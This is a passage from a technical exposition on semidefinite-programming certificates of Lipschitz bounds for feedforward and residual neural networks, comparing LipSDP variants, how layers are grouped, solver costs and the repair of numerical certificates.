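This Schur complement step gives the missing junction matrix. Layer $m$ satisfies its own inequality with this $X_{m-1}$ because the minimum of its quadratic form over $\Delta v_m$ is zero. The merged form is nonnegative for every $\Delta v_m$, including the minimizer, where it reduces to the merged form for the first $m-1$ layers, ending in $X_{m-1}$. The merged inequality therefore holds for those layers too. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single layer, for which the merged inequality and the layer's own inequality are the same.

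If $2\Lambda_m-X_m$ is singular, it has no inverse. However, any direction $z$ with $(2\Lambda_m-X_m)z=0$ also satisfies $z^\top\Lambda_mW_m=0$, just as a zero diagonal block forced its whole row to vanish in the previous section. Such directions have no cross terms with the rest of the matrix, so the proof removes them using an eigenvector decomposition and inverts $2\Lambda_m-X_m$ on the remaining directions.

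In the separate version, we can't eliminate the junction matrices by substituting the formula for $X_{m-1}$, because the formula is not linear in the multipliers and the result would no longer be a semidefinite program. Merging removes the same unknowns but keeps the problem linear by adding rows.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* uses the same kind of elimination on the cyclic matrix of a deep residual branch, to build networks rather than certify existing ones. It requires every successive Schur complement to be positive definite, and shows that this allows the same weights as the semidefinite program except in degenerate cases. Removing a signal from a cycle joins its two neighbours, but the last signal in a chain has only one neighbour, so removing it leaves a shorter chain, which is why the induction in Theorem 1 is simple.

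The chordal-graph proof by Xue and colleagues also shows that a set of multipliers solves LipSDP if and only if it solves the split program together with some choice of the smaller matrices.

### How much freedom a junction matrix has

For given multipliers and a given $\rho$, the backward recursion produces the smallest junction matrix compatible with the later layers, and a forward recursion from the input produces the largest one compatible with the earlier layers. A junction matrix is valid if it lies between these two in the ordering $\preceq$, and the merged inequality holds when at least one such matrix exists.

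The one-neuron network $f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)$ shows this with plain numbers. The last layer requires $X_1\ge4$. With $\lambda=4$, the first layer requires

$$X_1\le8-\frac{144}{\rho}.$$

At $\rho=40$, every $X_1$ from 4 to 4.4 works. At the optimum, $\rho=36$, only $X_1=4$ works. At $\rho=35$, the upper limit is 3.89, so no $X_1$ works.

For larger networks, GLipSDP formally requires positive definite junction matrices, while the recursion can return a singular one, as in the cosine example. This doesn't change the optimal value, though the solver may approach it without attaining it.

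Pauli and colleagues also checked the equivalence numerically. They generated fully connected networks with random weights, scaled so that the product of the spectral norms was 1, and found the same bounds with LipSDP and GLipSDP at depths of 2, 4 and 8. They then grouped the layers of 32-layer networks into 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 inequalities, which changed the computation time but not the bound. The 32-layer test adds little to the proof, however, because the bounds for such deep networks were close to zero after the scaling.

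### Residual blocks

Theorem 1 covers fully connected feedforward networks, and the GLipSDP paper does not extend it to residual networks. The following derivation extends it to residual blocks with a plain skip connection, with the network cut at the block boundaries.

Consider two blocks in a row, and let every letter stand for a change between two runs of the network. The first block has input $u$, hidden signals $p$ and output $y$. The second has input $y$, hidden signals $q$ and output $z$. Each output is the block's input plus a linear function of its hidden signals. Let $s_A(u,p)$ and $s_B(y,q)$ be the sums of the activation constraints in the two branches. The merged inequality is

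$$u^\top X_-u-z^\top X_+z-s_A(u,p)-s_B(y,q)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all }u,p,q.$$

As before, adding the separate inequalities gives the merged one, because the terms in $y^\top Xy$ cancel. For the converse, collect everything that involves the second block and maximise it over that block's hidden signals:

$$y^\top Xy:=\max_q\big(z^\top X_+z+s_B(y,q)\big).$$

The maximum is finite. Setting $u=y$ and $p=0$ switches off the first branch and makes $s_A$ zero, and the merged inequality then bounds the bracket above by $y^\top X_-y$ for every $q$. A quadratic function of $q$ that is bounded above attains its maximum, at a point that we can choose to depend linearly on $y$. The maximum is therefore a quadratic form in $y$, and its matrix $X$ is the missing junction matrix.

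Both separate inequalities now hold. The second block satisfies

$$y^\top Xy-z^\top X_+z-s_B(y,q)\ge0$$

because $X$ comes from the maximum. For the first block, $u^\top X_-u-y^\top Xy-s_A(u,p)$ is the smallest value that the merged expression takes as $q$ varies, and the merged expression is never negative. With more than two blocks, the same step removes one block at a time from the output end. The number of hidden layers in a branch doesn't matter, since $q$ can contain any number of signals.

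Two copies of the golden-ratio block, $y_1=u_1$ and $y_2=u_2-\phi(u_1)$, make a good test. Each has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.618, so multiplying their bounds gives 2.618. Together they compute $u_1$ and $u_2-2\phi(u_1)$, whose true constant is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. The merged inequality certifies exactly this, with both multipliers equal to $1+\sqrt2$. Maximising the second block's expression gives

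$$X\approx\begin{bmatrix}2.52&-0.63\\-0.63&1.26\end{bmatrix}.$$

With this matrix at the boundary, the first block's own inequality holds for $\rho=(1+\sqrt2)^2\approx5.83$, so the separate inequalities also certify the bound 2.414. The entry $-0.63$ reflects the fact that both blocks push the second coordinate in the same direction.

### Why the boundary is the right place to cut

Control theory has a close counterpart to Theorem 1. Willems showed in 1972 that if every part of a system is dissipative and the supplies on the connections cancel, the whole system is dissipative. Jokić and Nakić (2019), in *On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems*, proved a converse for linear systems. They start from a stability certificate for the whole network that is a sum of one quadratic function per subsystem. If the connections form no cycles, and under some technical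 conditions, each connection has a quadratic supply function that enters its two subsystems with opposite signs, and every subsystem is dissipative on its own with these supplies. They computed such functions for a small direct-current grid with two loads and a battery.

The supply functions of connected subsystems involve two signals, because the subsystems can influence each other in both directions. A layer of a feedforward network only sends its signal forward, so the supply function for each connection involves one signal and reduces to $\Delta v^\top X\Delta v$.

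The proof works by cutting one connection and treating the network as two systems. As Jokić and Nakić point out, this fails for a connection that belongs to a cycle, because cutting it leaves the two sides still connected by another route. They ignore the direction of the connections when looking for cycles, so a residual branch and its skip connection form one. Their remedy is to group subsystems until no cycles remain between the groups. For a residual network, that means treating each block as a unit and cutting only between blocks. (Cuts inside a branch need the pair matrices from the previous section.)

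### The dense inequality for a whole residual network

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* certifies a residual network in a single step. Its blocks are

$$y_i=y_{i-1}+G_i\,\phi(W_iy_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad y_0=x.$$

Write $r_i$ for the hidden signal of block $i$. The paper substitutes each block's output into the next one, so that the block outputs disappear:

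$$\Delta y_i=\Delta x+G_1\Delta r_1+\dots+G_i\Delta r_i.$$

The paper states the resulting inequality for GroupSort and for the Householder activation, which either leaves a group of neurons unchanged or reflects it. With slope-restricted activations, the same substitution gives for two blocks

$$\begin{bmatrix}(\rho-1)I&*&*\\-(G_1^\top+\Lambda_1W_1)&2\Lambda_1-G_1^\top G_1&*\\-(G_2^\top+\Lambda_2W_2)&-(G_2^\top+\Lambda_2W_2)G_1&2\Lambda_2-G_2^\top G_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

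where each star is the transpose of the block opposite it. In general no block is zero, and the same is true for any number of residual blocks. The paper calls the condition non-sparse and "non-trivial to break down" into smaller constraints.

The matrix is dense, but every block to the left of the diagonal in the row for $r_i$ starts with the same factor, $G_i^\top+\Lambda_iW_i$. They share this factor because residual block $i$ depends on the earlier residual blocks only through their sum, $y_{i-1}$. If we keep that sum as a signal, as in Lemma 12, the links between distant residual blocks disappear.

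This is easiest to see when $G_i=I$, the choice in all of the paper's residual experiments. Then $\Delta r_i=\Delta y_i-\Delta y_{i-1}$, so we can use the block outputs as coordinates in place of the hidden signals. The inequality becomes

$$\rho\|\Delta y_0\|^2-\|\Delta y_l\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^l2(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_{i-1})^\top\Lambda_i\big(W_i\Delta y_{i-1}-\Delta y_i+\Delta y_{i-1}\big)\ge0.$$

Each term in the sum contains only two neighbouring outputs, so the matrix in these coordinates is block tridiagonal, like LipSDP's. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect whether a quadratic form is nonnegative, so the dense inequality is equivalent to the block tridiagonal one and splits without loss into one inequality per block. The GroupSort constraints also involve only $W_i\Delta y_{i-1}$ and $\Delta r_i$, so they split in the same way. If the $G_i$ are not invertible, the block outputs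 can't replace the hidden signals as coordinates, but the derivation for residual blocks still applies.

For the eight-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the residual part has six blocks, and the dense inequality has 896 rows. Splitting this inequality gives six inequalities with 256 rows each and adds five junction matrices with 8,256 free entries each. The bound would stay the same, and the added unknowns determine whether the split saves time.

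Juston and colleagues also keep the block outputs, writing a residual network as the recursion $x_{k+1}=A_kx_k+B_kw_{k,n}$, where $w_{k,n}$ is the last hidden signal of block $k$. They then require each block to satisfy its own Lipschitz bound. This gives the right chain, but only one number per block passes along it.

The experiments on the dense inequality also illustrate the difference between removing a redundant variable and restricting a useful one. The paper's general GroupSort constraint has three unknowns per group, $\gamma$, $\nu$ and $\tau$, that express the preservation of sums. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in a group's sum before and after sorting, they contribute

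$$\gamma(a^2-b^2)+2\nu\,b(a-b)-2\tau\,a(a-b).$$

In the paper's tests, fixing either $\nu$ or $\tau$ at zero leaves the bound unchanged, but fixing both does not. The first result follows from the identity $a^2-b^2=a(a-b)+b(a-b)$, which makes any one of the three terms a combination of the other two. Fixing both $\nu$ and $\tau$ removes a constraint that no other constraint replaces, and on the five-layer residual network with 32 neurons per layer it raised the bound from 29.75 to 33.04.

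### When merging does tighten the bound

The converse needs the junction matrix that the minimisation or maximisation produces. A program that allows only diagonal matrices, multiples of the identity or some other special form may exclude that matrix. The separate inequalities can then give a looser bound, and merging can tighten it by removing the junction matrix and its restriction. For the two golden-ratio blocks, restricting the junction matrix to multiples of the identity gives a bound of 2.618, and merging the blocks brings it back to 2.414.

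Adding inequalities works for junction matrices of any form, so merging never loosens the bound in this case either. Merging the groups of any grouping gives a bound at least as tight as the original. For example, groups of four layers give a bound at least as tight as groups of two. Groups of two and groups of three cannot be compared this way, because each keeps a junction matrix that the other removes.

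*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* overlooks the loss of tightness from separating the layers. Its Theorem 5.1 states that, if the activations are 1-Lipschitz, LipSDP splits into one independent program per layer and the product of their bounds equals the LipSDP bound. But each independent program returns the spectral norm of its weight matrix, so the result is the ordinary product bound. The claimed equality fails for the network $|x|=\phi(x)+\phi(-x)$, where LipSDP certifies 1 and the product is 2. The product is still a valid bound, but it can be looser than LipSDP's.

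Some restrictions survive merging. GroupSort is one example. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* describes each sorting layer of a feedforward network by a structured matrix $T_k$, and with $\nu=\tau=0$ the merged inequality is block diagonal. It falls apart by itself into

$$\rho I\succeq W_1^\top T_1W_1,\qquad T_1\succeq W_2^\top T_2W_2,\qquad\dots,\qquad T_{l-1}\succeq W_l^\top W_l.$$

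Each $T_k$ is both a multiplier and a junction matrix. Its special form comes from what sorting preserves, so merging cannot remove it, and the split needs no extra unknowns. The diagonal matrices for max-pooling layers also come from the layer's own quadratic constraint.

Convolutional layers keep their restriction on junction matrices for a different reason. GLipSDP uses the same small junction matrix at every pixel, and its merged inequality for several convolutions also describes a single pixel position. Eliminating the later layers from that inequality therefore gives a small matrix of the permitted kind. This explains why Pauli and colleagues found the same bound for every grouping of a 16-layer convolutional network, even though its junction matrices were restricted.

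## How the number of variables affects solving time

When the junction matrices are unrestricted, every grouping of the layers gives the same bound, so the choice between groupings depends only on time and memory. Merging layers reduces the number of unknowns but makes the inequalities larger, and an increase in either adds to the solver's work.

### The cost of one step

Mosek, the commercial solver in most of the experiments below, uses an interior-point method. Such a method keeps every matrix positive definite while it approaches the optimum in Newton steps. Each step involves a linear system with one equation per unknown. For $p$ unknowns and one inequality with $m$ rows, the standard operation count per step is of order

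$$pm^3+p^2m^2+p^3.$$

The first two terms count the operations needed to set up the linear system, and the third counts those needed to solve it. *A Near Maximum Likelihood Decoding Algorithm for MIMO Systems*, a paper on decoding radio signals, gives this count and limits the number of steps to the order of $\sqrt m\log(1/\epsilon)$ for accuracy $\epsilon$. In practice a few dozen steps are usually enough, so solving time depends mostly on the number of operations per step. Better algorithms can reduce that number only to a limited extent when the data are dense. The method in *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) still needs about $pm^2$ operations per step, which is the number needed to read the input.

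The example network has 32 layers with activations, and every signal, including the input, has 64 entries. Every grouping has 2,048 multipliers, and each junction matrix adds 2,080 unknowns. The last two columns below show the number of operations per step that the formula gives for each grouping, in trillions and without constant factors.

| Grouping | Junction entries | Rows per inequality | Setting up | Solving the linear system |
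|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate layers | 64,480 | 128 | 9 | 294 |
| 16 groups of 2 | 31,200 | 192 | 10 | 37 |
| 8 groups of 4 | 14,560 | 320 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 4 groups of 8 | 6,240 | 576 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 2 groups of 16 | 2,080 | 1,088 | 31 | 0.07 |
| 1 group of 32 | 0 | 2,112 | 38 | 0.009 |

The total is smallest in the middle of the table. Memory use follows the number of unknowns more closely than the total does. The linear system, stored in full in double precision, takes 35 GB for separate layers, about 0.5 GB for four groups and 34 MB for the single inequality.

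These figures are pessimistic because they are calculated as if all the data were dense. A junction entry appears in only two inequalities, so it interacts only with the multipliers in those two inequalities and with entries of its own and the neighbouring junction matrices. Most entries in the linear system for separate layers are therefore zero, and a solver that exploits this needs far fewer than 294 trillion operations.

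### Timings for different groupings

Pauli and colleagues timed the groupings on their random networks, using Mosek on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The single inequality was faster than separate layers up to about 8 layers and slower beyond that. For 32 layers, an intermediate grouping was fastest, with 8 groups of 4 layers at width 32 and 4 groups of 8 layers at width 64.

The dense count agrees fairly well with this. It predicts that 8 groups of 4 will be fastest at both widths, which is right for width 32 and one step from the fastest grouping for width 64. But it predicts that separate layers will be much slower than the single inequality at 32 layers, and they were faster, presumably because Mosek takes advantage of the zeros in the linear system.

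If we ignore the cost of solving that system, a simple rule for the crossover follows. With $l$ layers of width $n$, the single inequality costs about $2l^4n^4$ operations per step and the separate ones about $4ln^6$, so separate layers win when

$$l^3>2n^2.$$

That gives about 13 layers at width 32 and 20 at width 64. The measured crossover came at fewer layers, so the rule is only a rough guide, but it explains why wider networks need more depth before splitting saves time.

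In the 16-layer convolutional network that Pauli and colleagues also regrouped, the number of unknowns depends on the number of channels but not on image size. With 64 channels, a junction matrix has 2,080 free entries, whereas an unrestricted matrix for the same signal on a 16-by-16 grid would have 134 million.

### Stacks of residual blocks

In a stack of 16 residual blocks of width 64, with two hidden layers in each branch, the inequality for one block has 192 rows because it covers the block's input and two hidden signals. The stack has 15 junction matrices with 31,200 entries in total. These counts match those in the table for 16 groups of 2. Merging the blocks four at a time gives 576 rows per inequality and 6,240 junction entries, the same as for four groups of 8.

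The table's first row is not available for residual networks, because the three signals of a block form a single clique and the block cannot be cut. Merged inequalities also contain fewer zeros than in the feedforward case. The single inequality for the whole stack, written in terms of the input and the hidden signals, has nonzero entries in about 56% of its matrix blocks, compared with 9% for the feedforward network. A solver or eigenvalue routine that relies on sparse matrices therefore gains less from merging residual blocks.

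The dense inequality for the eight-layer residual MaxMin network took 4,629 seconds. Splitting the network's six blocks would probably have made the computation slower, because it would add 41,280 unknowns and, by the rule, the crossover at width 128 is at 32 blocks.

### Chordal-LipSDP

Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-LipSDP, their chordal version of LipSDP, on 50 random-weight networks with widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50. They ran Mosek with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on a 28-core machine with 125 GB of memory. Chordal-LipSDP was clearly faster than LipSDP from a depth of about 20, but not necessarily at depths of 10 or less. The rule above puts the crossover between 6 and 17 layers for these widths.

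Chordal-LipSDP has the same optimum as GLipSDP but uses more unknowns to describe the split. It gives every clique a full matrix of unknowns and requires these matrices to add up to the LipSDP matrix. The 32-layer example has 32 matrices with 8,256 entries each, or 264,192 unknowns, and 199,712 equations linking them. The difference is 64,480, the number of junction entries in GLipSDP. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor results on shallow networks to the overhead of the many small constraints and the large equality constraint.

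Solving time also depends on whether the solver is given the original semidefinite program or its dual, a second program that normally has the same optimal value. Xue and colleagues found that solving the dual of LipSDP was almost always much faster than solving LipSDP directly, but that using the dual of Chordal-LipSDP gave no noticeable speedup. A timing comparison that only solves LipSDP directly can therefore overstate the speedup from splitting.

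### Replacing the inequality by a penalty

Another way to save memory is to give up interior-point methods. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduce EP-LipSDP (EP for "exact penalty"), which moves the matrix inequality into the objective as a penalty on its largest violation. A gradient method can then minimise this objective on a graphics processor without forming the large linear system.

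A penalty that is too small would make violations worthwhile, so the method needs to know how large is large enough. Take one hidden layer and one output, $f(x)=W_2\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and let $a_i$ be the squared length of row $i$ of $W_1$. Since the activation never magnifies a change, $\Delta v_i^2\le a_i$ whenever $\|\Delta x\|=1$. This is redundant information, but adding it with its own multipliers $\kappa_i\ge0$ limits the size of the vectors that matter. With $\gamma\ge0$, the quadratic form becomes

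$$\begin{aligned}q={}&\Big(\gamma+\sum_ia_i\kappa_i-\zeta\Big)t^2-\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2+2t\,W_2\Delta v\\&+2\Delta v^\top\Lambda(W_1\Delta x-\Delta v)-\sum_i\kappa_i\Delta v_i^2.\end{aligned}$$

If $q$ is never positive, $\zeta/2$ is a Lipschitz bound. EP-LipSDP instead minimises

$$\zeta+\Big(2+\sum_ia_i\Big)\max\big(0,\lambda_{\max}(C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the matrix of $q$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues prove that half the minimum equals the LipSDP bound, and they extend the result to deeper networks.

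The method can stop at any time and return half the current objective as a certified bound, provided that it evaluates $\lambda_{\max}$ accurately. For a real pair of inputs with $\|\Delta x\|=1$ and $t=1$, the $\gamma$ terms in $q$ cancel and the remaining terms have a nonnegative sum, so $q\ge2W_2\Delta v-\zeta$. The vector $(1,\Delta x,\Delta v)$ has squared length at most $2+\sum_ia_i$, so $q$ cannot exceed the penalty. Therefore $2W_2\Delta v\le\zeta+\text{penalty}$.

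During the optimisation, Wang and colleagues approximate the eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Lanczos can underestimate the largest eigenvalue, so they also compute it exactly. Their results for a single output of each classifier were:

| Network | Rows | Product bound | LipSDP with Mosek | First-order method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
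| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 in 179 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 in 2,777 s |

The paper lists 128 hidden neurons for the first network, but the parameter count and matrix size both correspond to 256. Mosek ran on a CPU and the first-order method on a GPU, so their times are not directly comparable. The memory result is more informative, as Mosek needed more than 528 GB at 4,021 rows.

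The optimum is the same in theory, but a gradient method may stop well short of it. On the convolutional MNIST network, using exact eigenvalues throughout lowered the bound from 14.76 to 13.08 and took 559 seconds. The starting point matters more. Wang and colleagues start from multipliers that reproduce the product bound, so the result can only improve on it. From a random start, the method returned a bound of 2,202 for the same network. They also applied the method to AlexNet, an image classifier for the much larger ImageNet dataset, and got a bound 73% below the product bound. To do this they split the network and multiplied the bounds of the parts, so the method could no longer reach the LipSDP optimum.

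In a 2026 review of scalable methods, Wang, Seiler and colleagues identify EP-LipSDP as the one that preserves the optimum. The faster alternatives, such as *ECLipsE* (2024) and its extension to local bounds, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), start from an exact layer-by-layer factorisation but choose the multipliers in ways that can loosen the bound.

### Turning solver output into a certificate

A solver stops when its answer is accurate to some tolerance, so a matrix that should be positive semidefinite may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. The returned $\rho$ can then be slightly too small to be a Lipschitz bound. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) avoided Mosek partly because they saw it return solutions that slightly violated equality constraints.

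The repair is simple because any nonnegative multipliers are valid. We can discard the solver's $\rho$ and junction matrices, set negative multipliers to zero and recompute everything else. For a feedforward network, we start from $X_{l-1}=W_l^\top W_l$ and recover the other junction matrices by backward recursion, checking at each layer that $2\Lambda_k-X_k$ is positive definite. The largest eigenvalue of $X_0$ is a valid $\rho$. If a check fails, increasing that layer's multipliers fixes it but loosens the bound. Wang, Seiler and colleagues use the same kind of recursion in the forward direction.

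In the one-neuron example $f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)$, suppose the solver returns $\lambda=3.99$ and $\rho=35.9999$. This would certify a constant just below the true value of 6. Recomputing $\rho$ from $\lambda$ gives a valid value, $\rho=9\lambda^2/(2\lambda-4)\approx36.0002$. The error in $\lambda$ has little effect on $\rho$ because the bound is flat near the best multiplier.

For a residual block with one hidden layer, the Schur complement of Lemma 12 gives the corresponding step:

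$$X_-=X+(W_1^\top\Lambda+XW_2)(2\Lambda-W_2^\top XW_2)^{-1}(\Lambda W_1+W_2^\top X).$$

For longer branches, the inverse involves all the hidden signals of the block at once. A stack needs one such step per block, so checking a solution takes much less time than finding it.

Another repair keeps the solver's $\rho$ and adds a safety margin. If the smallest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix is $-\epsilon$, then

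$$\rho+\epsilon\Big(1+\sum_k\|W_1\|^2\cdots\|W_k\|^2\Big)$$

is valid, where the sum runs over the hidden layers, since the products limit how large the hidden changes can be. With 32 hidden layers of spectral norm 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the margin is 0.000033. With spectral norm 2, it is about $2.5\times10^{13}$, so deep networks need the recursion or a rescaling of the weights. Either repair still involves rounding errors. Interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number, can account for these too.

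### Strict feasibility and depth

Interior-point methods also need the program to be strictly feasible, meaning that some solution makes its matrices positive definite, not just semidefinite. Without such a solution, the solver can become unstable or fail to identify the optimum.

Ueda and colleagues found that a related class of programs loses strict feasibility as the network gets deeper. These programs check whether any perturbation up to a given size can change the network's answer for one image. The unknown is a matrix that stands for all products of the neurons' values. For ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, Ueda and colleagues used 512-bit arithmetic to calculate the largest possible value of this matrix's smallest eigenvalue. On MNIST, the average fell from about $2\times10^{-5}$ at 2 layers to $4\times10^{-9}$ at 8. From 10 layers on, it was zero up to numerical error. The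 solver finished 98% of the problems at 8 layers, 18% at 10 and none at 16.

One cause is a neuron that stays off for every allowed perturbation. Its squared value must be zero, which puts a zero on the diagonal of the matrix, so the matrix cannot be positive definite. Neurons with small weights and biases have a similar effect because they force a diagonal entry to be close to zero. The most effective remedy was to remove the upper and lower limits that earlier programs included for every hidden neuron. This raised the success rate from 0% to 100% at 12 layers, and to 66% at 16 layers, with little loss of tightness.

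The Lipschitz programs are less prone to this problem. We can make the LipSDP matrix positive definite at any depth by choosing large enough multipliers, working backwards from the output, and then a large enough $\rho$. The dual program also has an interior, unless some neuron's incoming weights are all zero. Its unknown is a matrix of averaged products of changes. We can construct a strictly feasible one by drawing $\Delta x$ at random and setting each neuron's output change to half its input change plus a little independent noise.

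But this interior can become thin. If every layer has spectral norm $1/2$, then after 16 layers some diagonal entries of the dual matrix are at most $4^{-16}\approx2\times10^{-10}$, far below Mosek's usual tolerance. Rescaling each weight matrix to norm 1 and multiplying the final bound by the removed factors avoids this without changing the result. Xue and colleagues also found that scaling the weights helped on larger problems. In a residual block, the skip connection fixes the scale of the output relative to the input, so only the hidden signals can be rescaled. Multiplying their incoming weights by a constant and dividing their outgoing weights by the same constant does this.

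Verifying a single input makes it easier to reduce the number of variables. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) splits its program into one matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and removes neurons that are always on or always off near the given image. A global Lipschitz bound has to hold for all inputs, so one can rarely rule out either state for a neuron.

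## Reductions that loosen the bound

Merging removes junction matrices without taking any useful freedom away from the solver, but other ways of shrinking the program do take some away. We can restrict the junction matrices, tie the multipliers together, drop terms from the constraint on the activations, or fix the variables one layer at a time. In all four cases, every solution of the smaller program is also a solution of the original one, so the bound remains valid and can only stay the same or rise.

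### One number at each junction

Suppose every junction matrix has to be a multiple of the identity, $X_k=c_kI$. The inequality for block $k$ then gives

$$c_{k-1}\|\Delta u\|^2\ge c_k\|\Delta y\|^2,$$

which means that the block has the Lipschitz bound $\sqrt{c_{k-1}/c_k}$. When we multiply these bounds over the whole network, every $c_k$ cancels except $c_0=\rho$ and $c_l=1$, and the product is $\sqrt\rho$. Restricting the junction matrices in this way is therefore the same as splitting with multiplication. It has the practical advantage that a separate computer can solve each block, but it discards all information about direction.

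Two residual blocks on two coordinates show the cost. The first block can double the first coordinate and the second block can double the second:

$$y_1=u_1+\phi(u_1),\quad y_2=u_2,\qquad\qquad z_1=y_1,\quad z_2=y_2+\phi(y_2).$$

With ReLUs, each block has Lipschitz constant 2. So do the two together, because no coordinate ever doubles twice.

The calculation starts from $X=I$ at the output and works backwards. The second block multiplies only the second diagonal entry by 4, so the junction matrix between the blocks is $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. The first block multiplies only the first entry by 4, which gives $4I$ at the input and a certified bound of 2. If the junction matrix is restricted to the form $cI$, it has to cover the larger entry, so $c=4$. The first block then raises the first entry to 16, and the certified bound is 4.

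Merging the blocks brings the bound back to 2 with no junction matrix at all. With $\rho=4$ and both multipliers equal to 2, the merged quadratic form is

$$3(\Delta u_1-\Delta r)^2+3(\Delta u_2-\Delta q)^2,$$

where $r$ and $q$ are the two hidden signals. The gap grows quickly with depth. For ten such blocks on ten coordinates, diagonal junction matrices certify 2 and scalar ones certify 1024.

A diagonal matrix is enough here only because the blocks act along the coordinate axes. Rotate the example by 45 degrees, so that the first block doubles signals along $c=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the second along $d=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

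$$y=u+c\,\phi(c^\top u),\qquad z=y+d\,\phi(d^\top y).$$

The true constant is still 2, and a full junction matrix still certifies it, with

$$X=I+3dd^\top=\begin{bmatrix}2.5&-1.5\\-1.5&2.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

A diagonal matrix with entries $p$ and $q$ must be at least as large as this one, which requires $(p-2.5)(q-2.5)\ge2.25$ and therefore $p+q\ge8$. The first block can double a change along $c$, so $\rho\ge4c^\top Xc=2(p+q)\ge16$, and the diagonal matrix does no better than the scalar.

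For the earlier stack of 16 blocks of width 64, making the junction matrices diagonal reduces their total number of entries from 31,200 to 960. How much this loosens the bound depends on how the blocks line up with the coordinates.

A few cuts can cost little. In the experiments in *ECLipsE*, LipSDP-Neuron with a splitting size of 5 certified 0.758 times the product of spectral norms for a random 50-layer feedforward network of width 150. A method that did not split the network reached 0.744. At width 200 the two figures were 0.785 and 0.773. (Measurements of splitting on 18-layer residual networks come in the next section.)

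### One multiplier per layer

LipSDP-Layer replaces each layer's multipliers with a single number. The best available measurement of how much this loosens the bound is in *ECLipsE*, where Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipSDP with and without this reduction on the same ReLU networks, which had random weights, four inputs and one output. The table gives the certified bounds at width 20 as fractions of the product bound. It also includes the two ECLipsE methods, which fix the multipliers layer by layer, for comparison.

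| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| 50 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| 75 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.518 | 0.521 |

Tying the multipliers raised the bound by about 10% for two layers, 63% for 50 and 97% for 75. The increase was smaller in wider networks, presumably because the neurons in a wide random layer resemble each other more closely. At width 100, it was 9% for two layers and 12% for 20. On three-layer MNIST classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, all the methods gave very similar bounds.

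The CPLip bounds reported in the same experiments are almost certainly too small by a factor of 2. They are about half those of LipSDP-Layer, and the paper calls CPLip, which Combettes and Pesquet developed, the most accurate method for smaller networks. CPLip writes each activation layer as the average of the identity and a map that never magnifies a change, expands the network into a sum, and applies the triangle inequality. LipSDP-Layer allows exactly the same changes at each layer but doesn't use the triangle inequality, so its bound can never be higher than CPLip's. Doubling the printed CPLip values puts them almost exactly level with LipSDP-Layer, as expected.

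The time saved by tying multipliers depends on the shape of the network. Fazlyab and colleagues report 735 seconds for LipSDP-Neuron and 473 for LipSDP-Layer on a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. Replacing 3,000 multipliers with one saved only about a third of the time, because the matrix stays the same size. On a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, split into five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron took 708 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 216.

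There is a cheap way to avoid some of the loss. Instead of making the multipliers in a layer equal, we can fix their ratios and leave only their overall size to the solver:

$$\lambda_i=\kappa\,\frac{\|\text{weights out of neuron }i\|}{\|\text{weights into neuron }i\|}.$$

Each layer still has one unknown, $\kappa$. For the earlier network $(\phi(10x_1),\,10\,\phi(x_2))$, the ratios are 0.1 and 10, and $\kappa=10$ gives the optimal multipliers 1 and 100. The certified bound falls from 50.5 to the true value of 10.

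This works for any single hidden layer whose neurons share no inputs or outputs. If neuron $i$ has gain $g_i$, the product of the sizes of its two weights, the LipSDP condition becomes

$$\rho\ge\frac{\kappa^2g_i}{2\kappa-g_i}.$$

With $\kappa$ equal to the largest gain $G$, the right-hand side is at most $G^2$ for every neuron, so the certified bound is $G$. This is not guaranteed for layers that mix their neurons, but any choice of ratios gives a valid bound.

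Tying loosens the bound more for networks that sort their neurons. In the feedforward GroupSort constraints of *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, the multiplier $T_k$ is also the junction matrix, so setting $T_k=\lambda_kI$ reduces the bound to the product of spectral norms. The paper also lists a compromise with two unknowns per layer, which keeps one shared weight on the group sums.

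### Fewer terms in the activation constraint

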